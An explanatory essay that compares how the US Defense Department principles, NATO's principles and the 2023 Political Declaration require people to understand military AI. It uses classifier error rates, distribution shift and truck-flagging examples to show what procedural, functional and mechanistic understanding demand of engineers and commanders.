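# What the US, NATO and Political Declaration Principles on Military AI Require People to Understand

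## The three texts and the problem of opaque models

Between 2020 and 2023, the US Department of Defense, NATO and a group of states convened by the United States each adopted principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces. Much of the content, such as lawful use, testing and a way to switch the system off, is familiar from other military policy. Each text also has an *understanding clause*, a sentence requiring either that military AI be understandable or that the people who build, approve or use it understand it. Such a clause is harder to apply to AI than to a truck or a radio, because engineers do not write out the behaviour of most modern AI systems line by line and often cannot tell why a system produced a particular output.

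### Who adopted the texts, and what force they have

The Department of Defense (DoD) principles came first. Then Secretary of Defense Mark Esper issued them in a memorandum, and the Department of Defense (2021) dates their adoption to 21 February 2020. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, Esper acted on recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, which had consulted industry, universities and the public for 15 months. The five principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and "traceable" is the one that requires people to understand the AI. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary specified that they cover all of the department's AI "of any scale", including business software and autonomous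 systems. The memorandum directs the department's own staff. Congress did not enact it, and a later secretary can amend or withdraw it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, still describes the principles as the basis of Responsible AI, the department's programme for putting them into practice.

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It contains six Principles of Responsible Use, including "Explainability and Traceability". NATO applies the principles to all types of AI application and treats them as a baseline for its members, some of which already had national principles. The allies commit to the principles, but the strategy is not a treaty and does not change their existing national and international obligations.

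The third text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States developed it, unveiled it on 16 February 2023 at a summit in The Hague, and invited other states to endorse it; 32 had done so by 1 November that year. The current wording dates from November 2023, and AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces it in full as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The Declaration is not legally binding and does not add to states' obligations under international law. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" covers software for payroll, recruiting and promotion as well as weapons and battlefield decision aids. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped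 to develop the text, so their commentary is good evidence of what the drafters meant, though it has no official status.

None of the three texts gives outsiders a legal claim against a military that deploys a system its own people do not understand. Their effect depends on how defence ministries apply them internally.

The US Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War, although a formal change of name needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). By November 2026 it had also renamed the office that leads its AI policy, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), as the Super Intelligence Office. The policy documents mostly use the older names.

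### Weapons and decision aids

Two uses of military AI place very different demands on the people involved. In a weapon with autonomous functions, software carries out part of an attack without further human input. For example, a small attack drone that loses its radio link in the last kilometre may use an onboard classifier to track a tank in its camera image and steer into it. In a decision-support system, software finds, ranks or recommends, and a person decides. The Pentagon's Maven, for example, picks out objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity.

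The Pentagon is working with both kinds. GAO found automatic target recognition among the uses it examined, and *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes the surveyed projects as including weapons for target recognition and for defeating camouflage. Maven has grown into a command platform, the Maven Smart System. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior official put its users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, in the conflict with Iran.

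A person in the decision is a safeguard only if that person has the time and the knowledge to disagree. The drone operator must learn whatever he needs to know about the classifier before launch, because he cannot query it in the final seconds. An analyst using Maven can in principle look at each result and reject it. But 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, which gives some idea of the tempo, although the figure does not show how many of them the software proposed or how many people shared the checking.

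### How a learned classifier works

Both examples depend on an image classifier, software that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as types of vehicle. Hand-written rules (a turret and tracks mean a tank) quickly fail when there is mud, shadow or an odd viewing angle, so developers instead collect labelled pictures and use an optimisation procedure to find the classifier's settings.

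To a computer a picture is a grid of numbers. A grey image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 of them, one brightness value for each pixel. A neural network multiplies these values by adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, adds up the products, passes each sum through a fixed curve, and feeds the results to another layer, which does the same with parameters of its own. The last layer yields one score *s* for each of the *K* classes, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

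*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*_K)]

Training adjusts the parameters until the probabilities fit the labels. For each picture the procedure computes an error, *L* = −ln(*p* of the correct class). If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, the error is 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Calculus then shows, for every parameter *θ*, which direction of change would reduce the error, and the procedure takes a small step that way:

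new *θ* = old *θ* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*θ*)

where *η* is the step size. It repeats this over thousands of pictures, usually in several passes. Nothing in the procedure mentions turrets or tracks. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it in their survey of research on the insides of neural networks.

The result is an *opaque model*, a learned model whose workings nobody can read from its parameters as rules a person can follow. Opacity differs from secrecy, because even an engineer who has full access and prints every parameter learns little from them. A single parameter has no meaning apart from the millions of others it works with. The network's individual units, its neurons, do not correspond neatly to things in the world either. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several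 apparently unrelated concepts. Their survey deals mainly with language models, but researchers had already found such neurons in image classifiers.

Opaque models can be partly understood. Researchers showed in 2014 that the early layers of one image network detected edges and the deeper layers detected more complex patterns. Heatmaps can mark the regions of a picture that most influenced an answer, but they do not show what the network did with the information there. Barez and colleagues also report that different methods can give quite different maps for the same answer. Accounts of the internal computation explain more, but they are often incomplete. An analyst may find one pathway that contributes to a result without knowing how many others do.

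### Why accuracy falls when conditions change

Opacity matters more because test scores often do not carry over to the field. The usual cause is *distribution shift*, which *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines as a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives after deployment.

An experiment with radar images shows how large the effect can be. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a standard network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle, using 19,584 images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right on 96.8% of new images from those scenes, but on only 22.8% of images from a factory, a city and woodland (guessing would give 2.5%). Published results for comparable networks on the same test range from 12.9% to 33.6%, so the choice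 of network does not explain the drop.

The ground around the vehicles explains part of the loss. In a separate test, with all the scenes mixed together, Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what remained. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 63.3% of the time. This shows that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network shown the whole image uses it. The change of scene provides better evidence that it does. In that test, a network that saw only the vehicle and a little ground around it scored 30.8%, 8 points more than one that saw the whole image, which the background had misled. But 30.8% is still a poor score, so most of the loss must have other causes, which the experiment does not identify.

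More training data does not reliably solve the problem. When Shaya tested a network on vehicles at a radar viewing angle 45 degrees away from any in its training data, accuracy was 22.4%. He then added training images at the test angle for most vehicle types. Accuracy on the types left out fell to 9.0%, because the network now mostly misclassified them as vehicles it had seen at that angle. Few users would guess that adding images of one vehicle could make the software worse at recognising another.

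Ordinary camera images give similar results. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, added artificial blur, rain, snow or blacked-out areas to a dog-breed classifier's test pictures, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 38%. They also ran a general-purpose vision model on military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine, where it scored 81%, 88% and 45%; the 45% came from low-quality footage. The sample is small, at 289 images, but the spread is a good reason not to quote one accuracy figure for "military vehicles". Testers can work through the ways that software with written rules might fail, but Alblas and colleagues note that testing every possible picture is not feasible.

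A commander who hears only that Shaya's classifier is "97% accurate" has a correct figure and a badly wrong expectation.

### What "understanding" can mean

"Understanding" covers several sorts of knowledge, and a household smoke alarm is enough to separate them.

An organisation has *procedural understanding* of a system when it holds adequate records of the system and its own staff can read and audit them. A landlord has it if the file for each flat gives the alarm's model, installation date and test results, and someone in the office can understand the file. *Traceability*, a closely related idea, is the ability to follow, from records, how a system was built, tested and used. If the manufacturer recalls a faulty batch of alarms, a landlord with traceable records can identify which flats have them.

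A person has *functional understanding* of a system when they know what it does, how well, under which conditions, and how it fails. The tenant has it if she knows that the alarm detects smoke but not carbon monoxide, that burnt toast sets it off, and that a flat battery stops it from working, all of which she can know without understanding the physics.

*Mechanistic understanding* is knowledge of how the inside of a system, such as an AI model, turns an input into an output. In one common type of smoke alarm, a speck of radioactive material keeps a weak current flowing through the air in a small chamber. Smoke reduces the current, and when the current falls below a set level, the circuit triggers the siren. Someone who knows this can predict failures that nobody has listed, for instance that steam from a shower may also set off the siren.

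A person can easily have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The landlord's file may be perfect while the tenant wrongly believes that the alarm will warn her of carbon monoxide. A physicist may know all about the chamber and not know that a decorator has painted over the vents. Anyone who takes the trouble can acquire all three kinds of knowledge about the alarm. For the learned classifier, the mechanistic kind is mostly unavailable, even to its makers, but people can still obtain the other two. Records showing that every training image came from sandstone or bare soil would give an auditor reason to worry about woodland, and a test in woodland would measure the classifier's error rate there, though neither would show what the network computes.

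*Explainability* is the degree to which a person can be given a correct reason for a system's output. A plausible reason may still be false. If a smoke alarm sounds at night, "there is a fire" and "someone is showering with the door open" are both plausible, but only one is true. A military display that gives an analyst a plausible but false reason for a target match may do more harm than one that gives none, because it encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Steene and Jenks describe people who over-trust a machine and reflexively agree with its recommendations. In their reading of the Declaration, knowing a system's capabilities and limitations is a defence against this.

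The *relevant personnel*, the people an understanding clause covers, may include engineers, testers, operators, commanders and the officials who approve a system, and they do not all need the same knowledge. An engineer can spend months with the training data, while an operator may have seconds with a single image and a commander may have to approve the use of a system in a place where nobody has tested it. The texts qualify their requirements with words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" but set no level of knowledge for anyone, which leaves open what a commander, an operator and an engineer must each know before a military can claim to meet those requirements.

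## What each clause says and how its wording was settled

The table compares the US principle that the Department of Defense announced in February 2020, the principle that NATO adopted in October 2021, and measure G of the November 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It uses the operative words of each to show who must understand, what they must understand, how well, for what purpose, and by what means. Two of the three texts leave open whether they cover commanders, and anyone would have to establish that they do before saying how much they require a commander to know about a military AI system.

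| | US, "Traceable" | NATO, "Explainability and Traceability" | Declaration, measure G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must understand? | "relevant personnel" | No one named | "personnel who use or approve the use" |
| What? | "the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | "AI applications" | "the capabilities and limitations of those systems" |
| How well? | "appropriate understanding" | "appropriately understandable" | "sufficiently understand" |
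| For what purpose? | None stated | None stated | "appropriate context-informed judgments"; "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" |
| By what means? | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" | "review methodologies, sources, and procedures"; "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms" | Training |

### The US clause: from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel"

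The US wording began as outside advice. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, placed the duty on a profession. It called for the department's "AI engineering discipline" to be "sufficiently advanced" for "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of its AI systems. The Board compared AI to civil and chemical engineering before they became formal disciplines, when people built bridges and worked with dangerous materials and many accidents followed. It separately recommended that the department help the field mature.

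Four months later the department adopted a different sentence, which replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel". The department committed to having its AI "developed and deployed" so that these personnel have an appropriate understanding of the same three things: the technology, how developers make it and how it operates.

The new phrase, "relevant personnel", can cover many more people. A department whose engineers understood a target classifier would have satisfied the Board's wording even if no operator knew anything about it. It would not satisfy the adopted wording if operators count as relevant. The added word "deployed" suggests that they do, since operators and commanders mostly deal with systems already in service. The phrase may also cover people outside the department, such as a contractor's engineers, because it is not limited to "DoD personnel" as the first of the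 five principles, "responsible", is.

On the other hand, the clause no longer guarantees that any particular group will understand anything, whereas the Board's draft definitely covered technical experts. The principle gives no test for who is relevant and does not assign the decision to anyone. Megan Lamberth, a researcher at a Washington think tank, summarised the principles in *AI Ethical Principles* (2020), a commentary for the Singapore institute RSIS, and took "relevant" personnel to mean those involved in a system's life cycle. Steene and Jenks explain "relevant" in much the same way in the Declaration's measure on appropriate care, noting that different groups develop, deploy and use a system and not everyone does all three. This seems the natural reading for the US clause too. Relevance would then depend on a person's part in the work, so the relevant people would differ from one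 system to the next.

The Defense Innovation Board's longer supporting document explains under "responsible" that commanders and operators can answer for what they do with a system only if they have suitable information about its behaviour, relevant training and a grasp of the situation. The Board compared this to consent, which counts only if a person gives it voluntarily, intentionally and with the necessary information. It covered engineers' knowledge separately, under "traceable".

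The adopted "responsible" principle omits that second part. It requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and does not mention information or training. The widened "traceable" principle is therefore the only one of the five that expressly provides for a commander's knowledge. The department may have widened it for that reason, but it did not explain the change in its announcement.

Other edits changed the kind of duty. The Board offered its principles as a goal that the department "should set", and its sentence on traceability described the state of an engineering discipline. The department wrote "will" and made its AI capabilities the subject. An auditor can check a particular system against the adopted sentence more easily than decide whether a whole field of engineering is sufficiently advanced. Another edit loosened the wording. The Board's version required experts to understand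 the operational methods "of its AI systems", meaning the department's own, while the adopted text refers to methods "applicable to AI capabilities". Someone could argue from this that a general course on AI is enough. The drafters probably did not intend that, since the sentence opens with the department's own capabilities, but the Board's version would have ruled out that reading.

A smaller edit changed how the principle introduces its closing list of methodologies, data sources and documentation. The Board's draft has "including", which makes the list part of what the experts must understand. The adopted version has "including with", which makes the same items a means of producing understanding. In May 2021 the Department of Defense restated the principles in a memorandum and left out "with". The department presented the memorandum as a reaffirmation of the 2020 text, so the omission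 is more likely a copying error than a change of policy. The department needs the records under either wording, which affects only whether relevant personnel must know what is in them.

The Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States and 42 other countries had approved in May 2019. The Board's explanation also helps to show what the clause was for, since nearly all of it is about tracking where training data came from, who used a system and for what, and how the system performed once deployed.

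The Board discussed explanations of a model's outputs under "reliable", where it suggested that the level of explainability should depend on the mission, with more required where lives are at stake and perhaps none where little is at stake. In a recommendation on the opacity of AI, which it called the "black box" problem, it called for research into making AI results reproducible, which it expected to help. The Board evidently regarded opaque models as an open scientific problem, and it did not draft "traceable" to solve it.

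The department also wanted flexibility. Lamberth describes the principles as intentionally broad and to some extent vague, because they had to fit uses from logistics to combat and technology that did not yet exist. She quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as saying that the last thing they wanted was to "put handcuffs on the department". A phrase like "relevant personnel" suits that aim because it can cover a payroll clerk or a drone operator without amending the principle.

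### The NATO clause: understandable to no one in particular

NATO and its members commit themselves to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent". This wording describes a property of the software, whereas the US clause describes understanding that people have. The NATO clause does not identify anyone who must understand the application, and an application can be understandable without anyone having understood it. It can also be understandable to some people and not others. For example, a test report full of error rates may make a classifier clear to a statistician but not to a platoon commander.

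The rest of the principle is about procedure. Applications are to become understandable "through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures", including "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms" at NATO level, national level or both. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. Institutions can do all of this well without any operator learning anything. The clause's implied readers are most plausibly the reviewers and testers. Although the heading is "Explainability and Traceability", the text below it does not mention reasons for a system's outputs. It also does not mention records, unless "sources" and "procedures" are meant to cover them.

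NATO's other principles also do not specify who must understand the AI. "Responsibility and Accountability" calls for judgment, care and "clear human responsibility". "Governability" calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction", which is the closest the six principles come to mentioning an operator, but it does not specify what the operator should know.

Five of NATO's six principles begin with the words "AI applications will", and the sixth, on bias, has no human subject either. The US text calls for personnel to exercise judgment and care, while NATO's calls for applications to be developed and used with judgment and care, without specifying by whom. The absence of people from the understanding clause is part of this general drafting style and does not show that NATO decided to exempt users. NATO does not explain the style, but the reason may be that the alliance's members train and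 assign most of their own forces.

NATO's principles still closely resemble the US ones. NATO seems to have shortened the US list of "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" to "review methodologies, sources, and procedures", replacing auditing with review and dropping documentation. *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence* (Clark, 2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, said the similarity was no accident and attributed it largely to common values. NATO says it drew on its members' approaches and on work in international bodies. NATO also requires testing for "robustness", a term from the Board's 2019 draft that the US department had replaced with "effectiveness". This hints that NATO's drafters may have known the Board's draft, but robustness is a common word in engineering, so the match is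 weak evidence.

NATO kept the principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024, and it listed their further implementation among its priorities (NATO, 2024). The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups with defence uses, reprints them in an appendix to its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026). That version omits the words "through the use of" from the understanding clause, so that applications will be understandable and transparent "including review methodologies, sources, and procedures". As with the missing "with" in the American memorandum, the omission makes it unclear whether review is the way to make an application understandable or is itself one of the things that must be transparent. The 2021 text is still the one the allies agreed.

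### The Declaration: two versions in one year

The February 2023 Declaration was an American text. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, it brought the US and NATO principles to a wider group of states as twelve sets of best practices. By the end of October, the United States had not announced any endorsing states. The November version had ten measures. Later that month, Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* that 47 states had endorsed it. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes most of the differences between the versions to negotiation over individual words.

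The most important feature of the understanding clause is that it covers personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI. This was already in the February wording, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* gives point by point. Steene and Jenks interpret these people as operators and commanders. The wording would also cover an official who authorises a system for a particular operation without using it, but not an engineer who builds the system and hands it over.

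In the February text, training had two separate results. Personnel would sufficiently understand a system's capabilities and limitations, and they "can make context-informed judgments" about its use. The November text connects the two with "in order to", so people need the understanding to make the judgments. "Sufficiently" can therefore be measured against the decision a person has to take. The negotiators also added "appropriate" before "context-informed judgments". They removed a phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the separate measure on care, which leaves the understanding clause as the only one of the ten measures that mentions judgment.

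The November text adds a second purpose, to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The February version does not mention automation bias anywhere. Depp sees in the addition a stronger focus on how people and machines work together. The addition also changes what a training course has to achieve. A course could teach an analyst every published error rate of a target-recognition tool and still leave her in the habit of clicking "accept". Her instructors might have argued that such a course met the February wording, since she was able to make an informed judgment, but under the November wording they would also have to show that it did something about the habit. The Declaration cannot settle whether knowing a system's limits reduces over-trust, which is a question of psychology.

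Measure F, on how developers build the systems, also changed. In February, states were to develop military AI with "auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures, and documentation". The November version keeps the list but requires its contents to be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Depp calls this a sturdier commitment because the earlier text required only auditability, and he is right that transparency is new. But the February wording did not say who should be able to do the auditing, so a parliament or an outside inspector could at least have cited it. The November wording removed that possibility by limiting the duty to a state's own defence staff. Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not mean to require that anyone outside a state's defence establishment be able to understand or audit the material.

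Steene and Jenks also explain that measure F is meant to ensure that the relevant defence personnel understand the methods and documents and can audit them. Measures F and G together therefore cover roughly what the single US sentence covers. Under F, reviewers and engineers in the defence ministry can see how the system was developed, and under G, operators and commanders are trained in what it can and cannot do. This division between technical knowledge and commanders' knowledge is closer to the one the Defense Innovation Board had in mind in 2019 than to the text the US department adopted.

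Measure H also bears on the understanding clause, because nobody can state a system's limitations without knowing what it is for. Both versions of the measure require "explicit, well-defined uses", and measure I requires testing within those uses. Steene and Jenks point out that the vaguer the intended use, the more likely a system is to do something its makers did not intend, and that a well-defined use is easier to test. The phrase comes from the US principle "reliable". The department had altered the Board's draft of that principle too, which had used the phrase "domain of use". A domain suggests conditions as well as a task. "Distinguishing types of vehicle in radar images" is an explicit and fairly well-defined use, yet Shaya's classifier, which had that task, did badly in terrain unlike its training scenes. A commander who knew only the use would not expect this. A drafter can include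 the terrain in the definition of the use, but the wording does not require it.

Some changes loosened the text or removed commitments. In February, the U.S. Department of State (2023) introduced the list as "best practices" to apply across a system's life cycle. In November these became "measures" for states to implement "at relevant stages", which gives a state some freedom to decide when each one matters. The best-known deletion was a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Depp attributes this to many states' reluctance to appear to legitimise such weapons. A commitment to keep discussing implementation remains, in shorter form, among the promises at the end of the November text, although Depp writes that the negotiators abandoned it.

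### Common ground and differences

All three texts combine the understanding clause with requirements for defined uses and for testing within them, so none relies on understanding alone to make a system safe. None specifies the level of understanding required. None expressly requires a system to give a reason for a particular output, although NATO's term "understandable" could be read to require this.

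The three documents place the duty differently. The US principle states what one department "will" do with its own AI. NATO and its members likewise commit to what their applications "will" be. In the Declaration, states "should" ensure that certain things happen, and those closest to the decision to use the system must have the knowledge.

The drone with an onboard tank classifier shows how much the texts can differ. Suppose the developer has documented the classifier thoroughly and government testers have measured its errors in several kinds of terrain, but nobody has taught the operator or his commander when it fails. Measure G of the Declaration plainly covers this lack of training. The US principle covers it if the two men are "relevant personnel", and it would be odd to deny that they are. Under NATO's clause, a ministry could argue that the application is understandable and transparent,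 and cite the test reports as proof.

In the reverse case, the operator and commander know from long practice where the classifier fails, but the contractor refuses to tell the ministry where the training pictures came from. This is consistent with Measure G, because the people who use the system know its limits, but not with Measure F, because the data sources are neither transparent to defence staff nor auditable by them. The same objection applies under the US clause, which refers to "data sources". NATO's clause refers only to "sources", which could mean the sources of the data or the sources that a reviewer consults.

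## How much understanding the words demand

A ministry that wants to comply with the three clauses can read them as requiring procedural, functional or mechanistic understanding, and these readings differ greatly in how hard they are to meet. Procedural understanding requires records that the ministry's staff can audit. Functional understanding requires people who know how a system performs and fails. Mechanistic understanding requires knowledge of a model's inner workings that even its makers mostly lack, so a strict mechanistic reading would keep most learned models out of service. A clause can also require different kinds of understanding for different people. For example, an auditor may need records, while a commander needs working knowledge of the system.

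### The readings against the texts

The name of the US principle, "traceable", favours the procedural reading, as does its closing list of auditable methodologies, data sources and documentation. The Defense Innovation Board's advice on traceability was mostly about records, but the Board also suggested that the department could automatically feed hypothetical cases to systems that go on learning in service, and save the results as a history of how each system behaves. Anyone who read that history would learn something about what the system does as well as how people built it.

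The "traceable" principle that the US Department of Defense adopted requires personnel to "possess" an understanding that extends to "operational methods", so a full archive would not by itself satisfy it. Elsewhere in its supporting document, the Board wrote that commanders and operators must know how a system operates, how it should perform and how to use it safely and effectively. It added legal advisers to the people who need an appropriate understanding. This amounts to functional understanding, though the Board did not use that term. The Board also referred to "epistemic thresholds", the minimum levels of knowledge that a commander needs before anyone can hold her responsible, but it did not set any. These passages are weaker evidence than the principle itself because they come from the department's advisers and are not part of their explanation of "traceable".

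Commentators were already interpreting the Board's draft in different ways. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, took the principle to be about AI engineers, as the draft's phrase "technical experts" suggests. *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, summarised the same principle as maintaining sufficient understanding of AI capabilities, which is closer to the functional reading. The department's later switch to "relevant personnel" fits the CSIS summary better.

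In the US text, only the words "the technology" could be read as requiring people to understand how a system works internally. But the Defense Innovation Board left the black box problem to research, and it did not advise the Department of Defense to wait for the results. The department was already using learned image classifiers in Project Maven when it adopted the principles, and it continued to use them afterward.

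The US sentence is therefore best read as combining two requirements. Engineers, testers and auditors need records they can follow, while operators, commanders, legal advisers and approving officials need functional understanding. The wording expressly supports the need for records. The commander's need to know how a system performs is a good inference from "possess", "operational methods" and the change to "relevant personnel", but a reluctant official could dispute it. "Appropriate" could also oblige the engineers of a high-risk system to try whatever inspection methods exist, but nothing in the wording obliges them to succeed in explaining the whole model.

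NATO's clause is mainly procedural, since reviewers can carry out every check it lists and file the results. The same is true of the risk or impact assessments that the NATO strategy separately promises before deployment. The clause can also be read functionally, because validation should show how well an application does its job, and an application is hardly "understandable" if nobody could learn its limits from the results. That reading would apply more easily to testers and approving officials than to operators, whom the clause does not mention.

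The procedural reading of NATO's principle has the best support, though that support is only moderately firm because such a short clause could have more than one meaning. The principle's heading, "Explainability and Traceability", is the strongest textual support for a mechanistic reading in the three documents, and "transparent" in the sentence below it adds a little. But reviewers can apply the methods in that sentence to a model whose workings nobody can interpret, and the principles cover all types of AI application, including opaque ones. If the allies had meant to exclude neural networks, they probably would not have relied on a heading to do so.

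The Declaration gives the clearest answer because it covers procedural and functional understanding in separate measures. Measure F is procedural, while measure G's phrase "capabilities and limitations" is close to a definition of functional understanding. The stated purposes of measure G, context-informed judgment and less automation bias, would make little sense if good records were enough. Neither measure supports the mechanistic reading. The "methodologies" and "design procedures" in F refer to how people made the system, and a commander can learn a system's limits without learning its internal computation. Both conclusions are firm, and nothing else in the text that AGORA reproduces contradicts them.

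### What two error rates tell a commander

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a ministry buys software that searches drone video for military trucks. According to its test report, the software finds 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. A commander who will see the flags on a screen wants to know how many of the flagged trucks are actually military.

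On one road there are 1,000 trucks, of which 20 are military. The recogniser flags 19 of the 20. It also flags 2% of the 980 civilian trucks, which is about 20. Roughly half of the 39 flags are wrong. Near the front, 500 of the 1,000 trucks are military. The same software now flags 475 of them and 10 civilian trucks, so about 98% of its flags are right. If *m* is the number of military trucks among the 1,000, the share of flags that are right is

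0.95*m* / [0.95*m* + 0.02 × (1,000 − *m*)]

| Military trucks among 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Missed | Civilian trucks wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 20 | 49% |
| 160 | 152 | 8 | 17 | 90% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 10 | 98% |

The test report is accurate in every row. What changes is the traffic, and the report contains no information about that.

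If the ministry has only procedural understanding, its auditors can trace the two figures to a specific test, software version and set of pictures. They may notice that half the trucks in the test were military. If so, they would know why the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that 98% of flags were right in testing even though that figure does not apply to the road. The commander would know this only if somebody told her. She does benefit from the file without reading it. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders are entitled to assume that the systems their state issues comply with the law. But he limits this to use within the constraints the state has set, so she has to know them. And even if she can assume that the system is lawful in general, she cannot tell from that whether to believe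 a particular flag.

With functional understanding, she can estimate how likely a flag is to be correct. She knows that flags are less reliable where military trucks are rare, and her intelligence staff can estimate how rare they are on this road. She also knows where the testers measured the two rates. If they measured them in dry, open country, the rates may not hold in rain. If the software wrongly flags 6% of civilian trucks in rain, then on a wet day it will flag about 59 of them along with the 19 military ones, and about three in four flags will be wrong. She can decide to send a second drone to look at each flagged truck before anyone does anything else.

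Mechanistic understanding would not help her much with this decision. Someone who could follow every multiplication in the network would still not know how many military trucks use the road, because that fact is not in the network.

The published error rates alone are not enough for the "context-informed" judgment that the Declaration requires. The commander also needs to know the likely mix of traffic and whether conditions resemble those of the test, and she has to weigh the harm each kind of mistake would do. If a flag only turns a camera towards a truck, being wrong half the time wastes a few minutes, but the same error rate would be indefensible if each flag led directly to a missile strike.

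### When good scores hide a bad reason

So far, the commander could trust that the two rates describe a model that recognises trucks. Suppose instead that the developers photographed military trucks mostly on dirt tracks and civilian trucks mostly on paved roads. In the test pictures, which came from the same collection, 95% of the military trucks and 2% of the civilian ones are on dirt. A model that responds only to dirt will find 95% of the military trucks and wrongly flag 2% of the civilian ones, so its test report will be identical to the first one.

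During the harvest, 30% of the 980 civilian trucks are on farm tracks. The software flags these 294 trucks along with 19 military trucks, so about 6% of its flags are correct. If the enemy moves all 20 of its trucks onto the paved road, the software finds none of them.

Boothby raises this possibility when he asks whether good test results are enough to justify using a system. The software may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce disastrously wrong answers. The example is extreme, but Shaya's radar experiments showed that backgrounds alone can contain enough information to identify most of the missing vehicles.

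This is the best case for looking inside the model. A heatmap of the regions that most influenced each answer might show an engineer that the model was relying on the dirt rather than the truck. But testers could find the same flaw without opening the model if they thought to photograph military trucks on tarmac and civilian trucks on dirt, then count the errors. Inspection is valuable because it can suggest tests nobody had thought of, and people rarely think of all the ways two sets of photographs differ.

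The case raises the standard for functional understanding, though the clauses still don't require mechanistic understanding. Functional understanding includes knowing how a system fails, and a report that doesn't mention the dirt fails to provide that, however good the system's scores. Engineers and testers may need some knowledge of how the model works to write an adequate report. The commander needs to know only what they found, which is that the flags are unreliable where civilians use dirt tracks.

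### What explanations after the fact can add

A heatmap is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that engineers produce it for a finished model that people cannot interpret directly. Another type is the surrogate model. To build one, engineers run the opaque recogniser on thousands of pictures and record its outputs. They then describe each picture by a few features that people can read, such as the truck's length, its number of axles and the surface under its wheels, and fit a short decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) that reproduces those outputs as closely as possible. If the tree's first question is about the road surface, the engineers have a strong hint that something is wrong.

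It is only a hint, because the surrogate is a different model. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) notes that surrogates only approximate the original and that some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding". Even a high rate of agreement can mislead. On the road with 20 military trucks, the recogniser leaves about 961 of the 1,000 trucks unflagged, so a surrogate that never flagged anything would agree with it 96% of the time and explain none of its flags. A surrogate also cannot reveal a feature that the engineers left off their list. If the recogniser was responding to the road surface and nobody recorded it, the tree might attribute the flags to mud-coloured paint.

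Heatmaps have a weakness too, because Barez and colleagues report that different methods disagree. Engineers also can't tell from a heatmap or a surrogate whether a model will behave in new conditions as it did in the pictures they examined.

Combining systems makes explanation even harder. Software that recognises trucks might feed software that predicts routes, which feeds software that ranks targets. Boothby asks whether anyone could explain the final ranking. Explaining each part would not necessarily be enough, because a small error early in the chain can change every later result.

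Post-hoc explanations are therefore most useful to people with time to check them. An operator with seconds to decide cannot check whether a plausible reason is true. An engineer who sees that a heatmap highlights dirt can treat this as a hypothesis and photograph more trucks to test it, and investigators can do similar checks after an accident. The US National Academies, whose work Marijan cites, distinguish real-time displays of what a system is doing from explanations that look back at its reasons, and expect the explanations to be useful mainly when there is time to examine the system.

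### Whether users must be able to predict and explain

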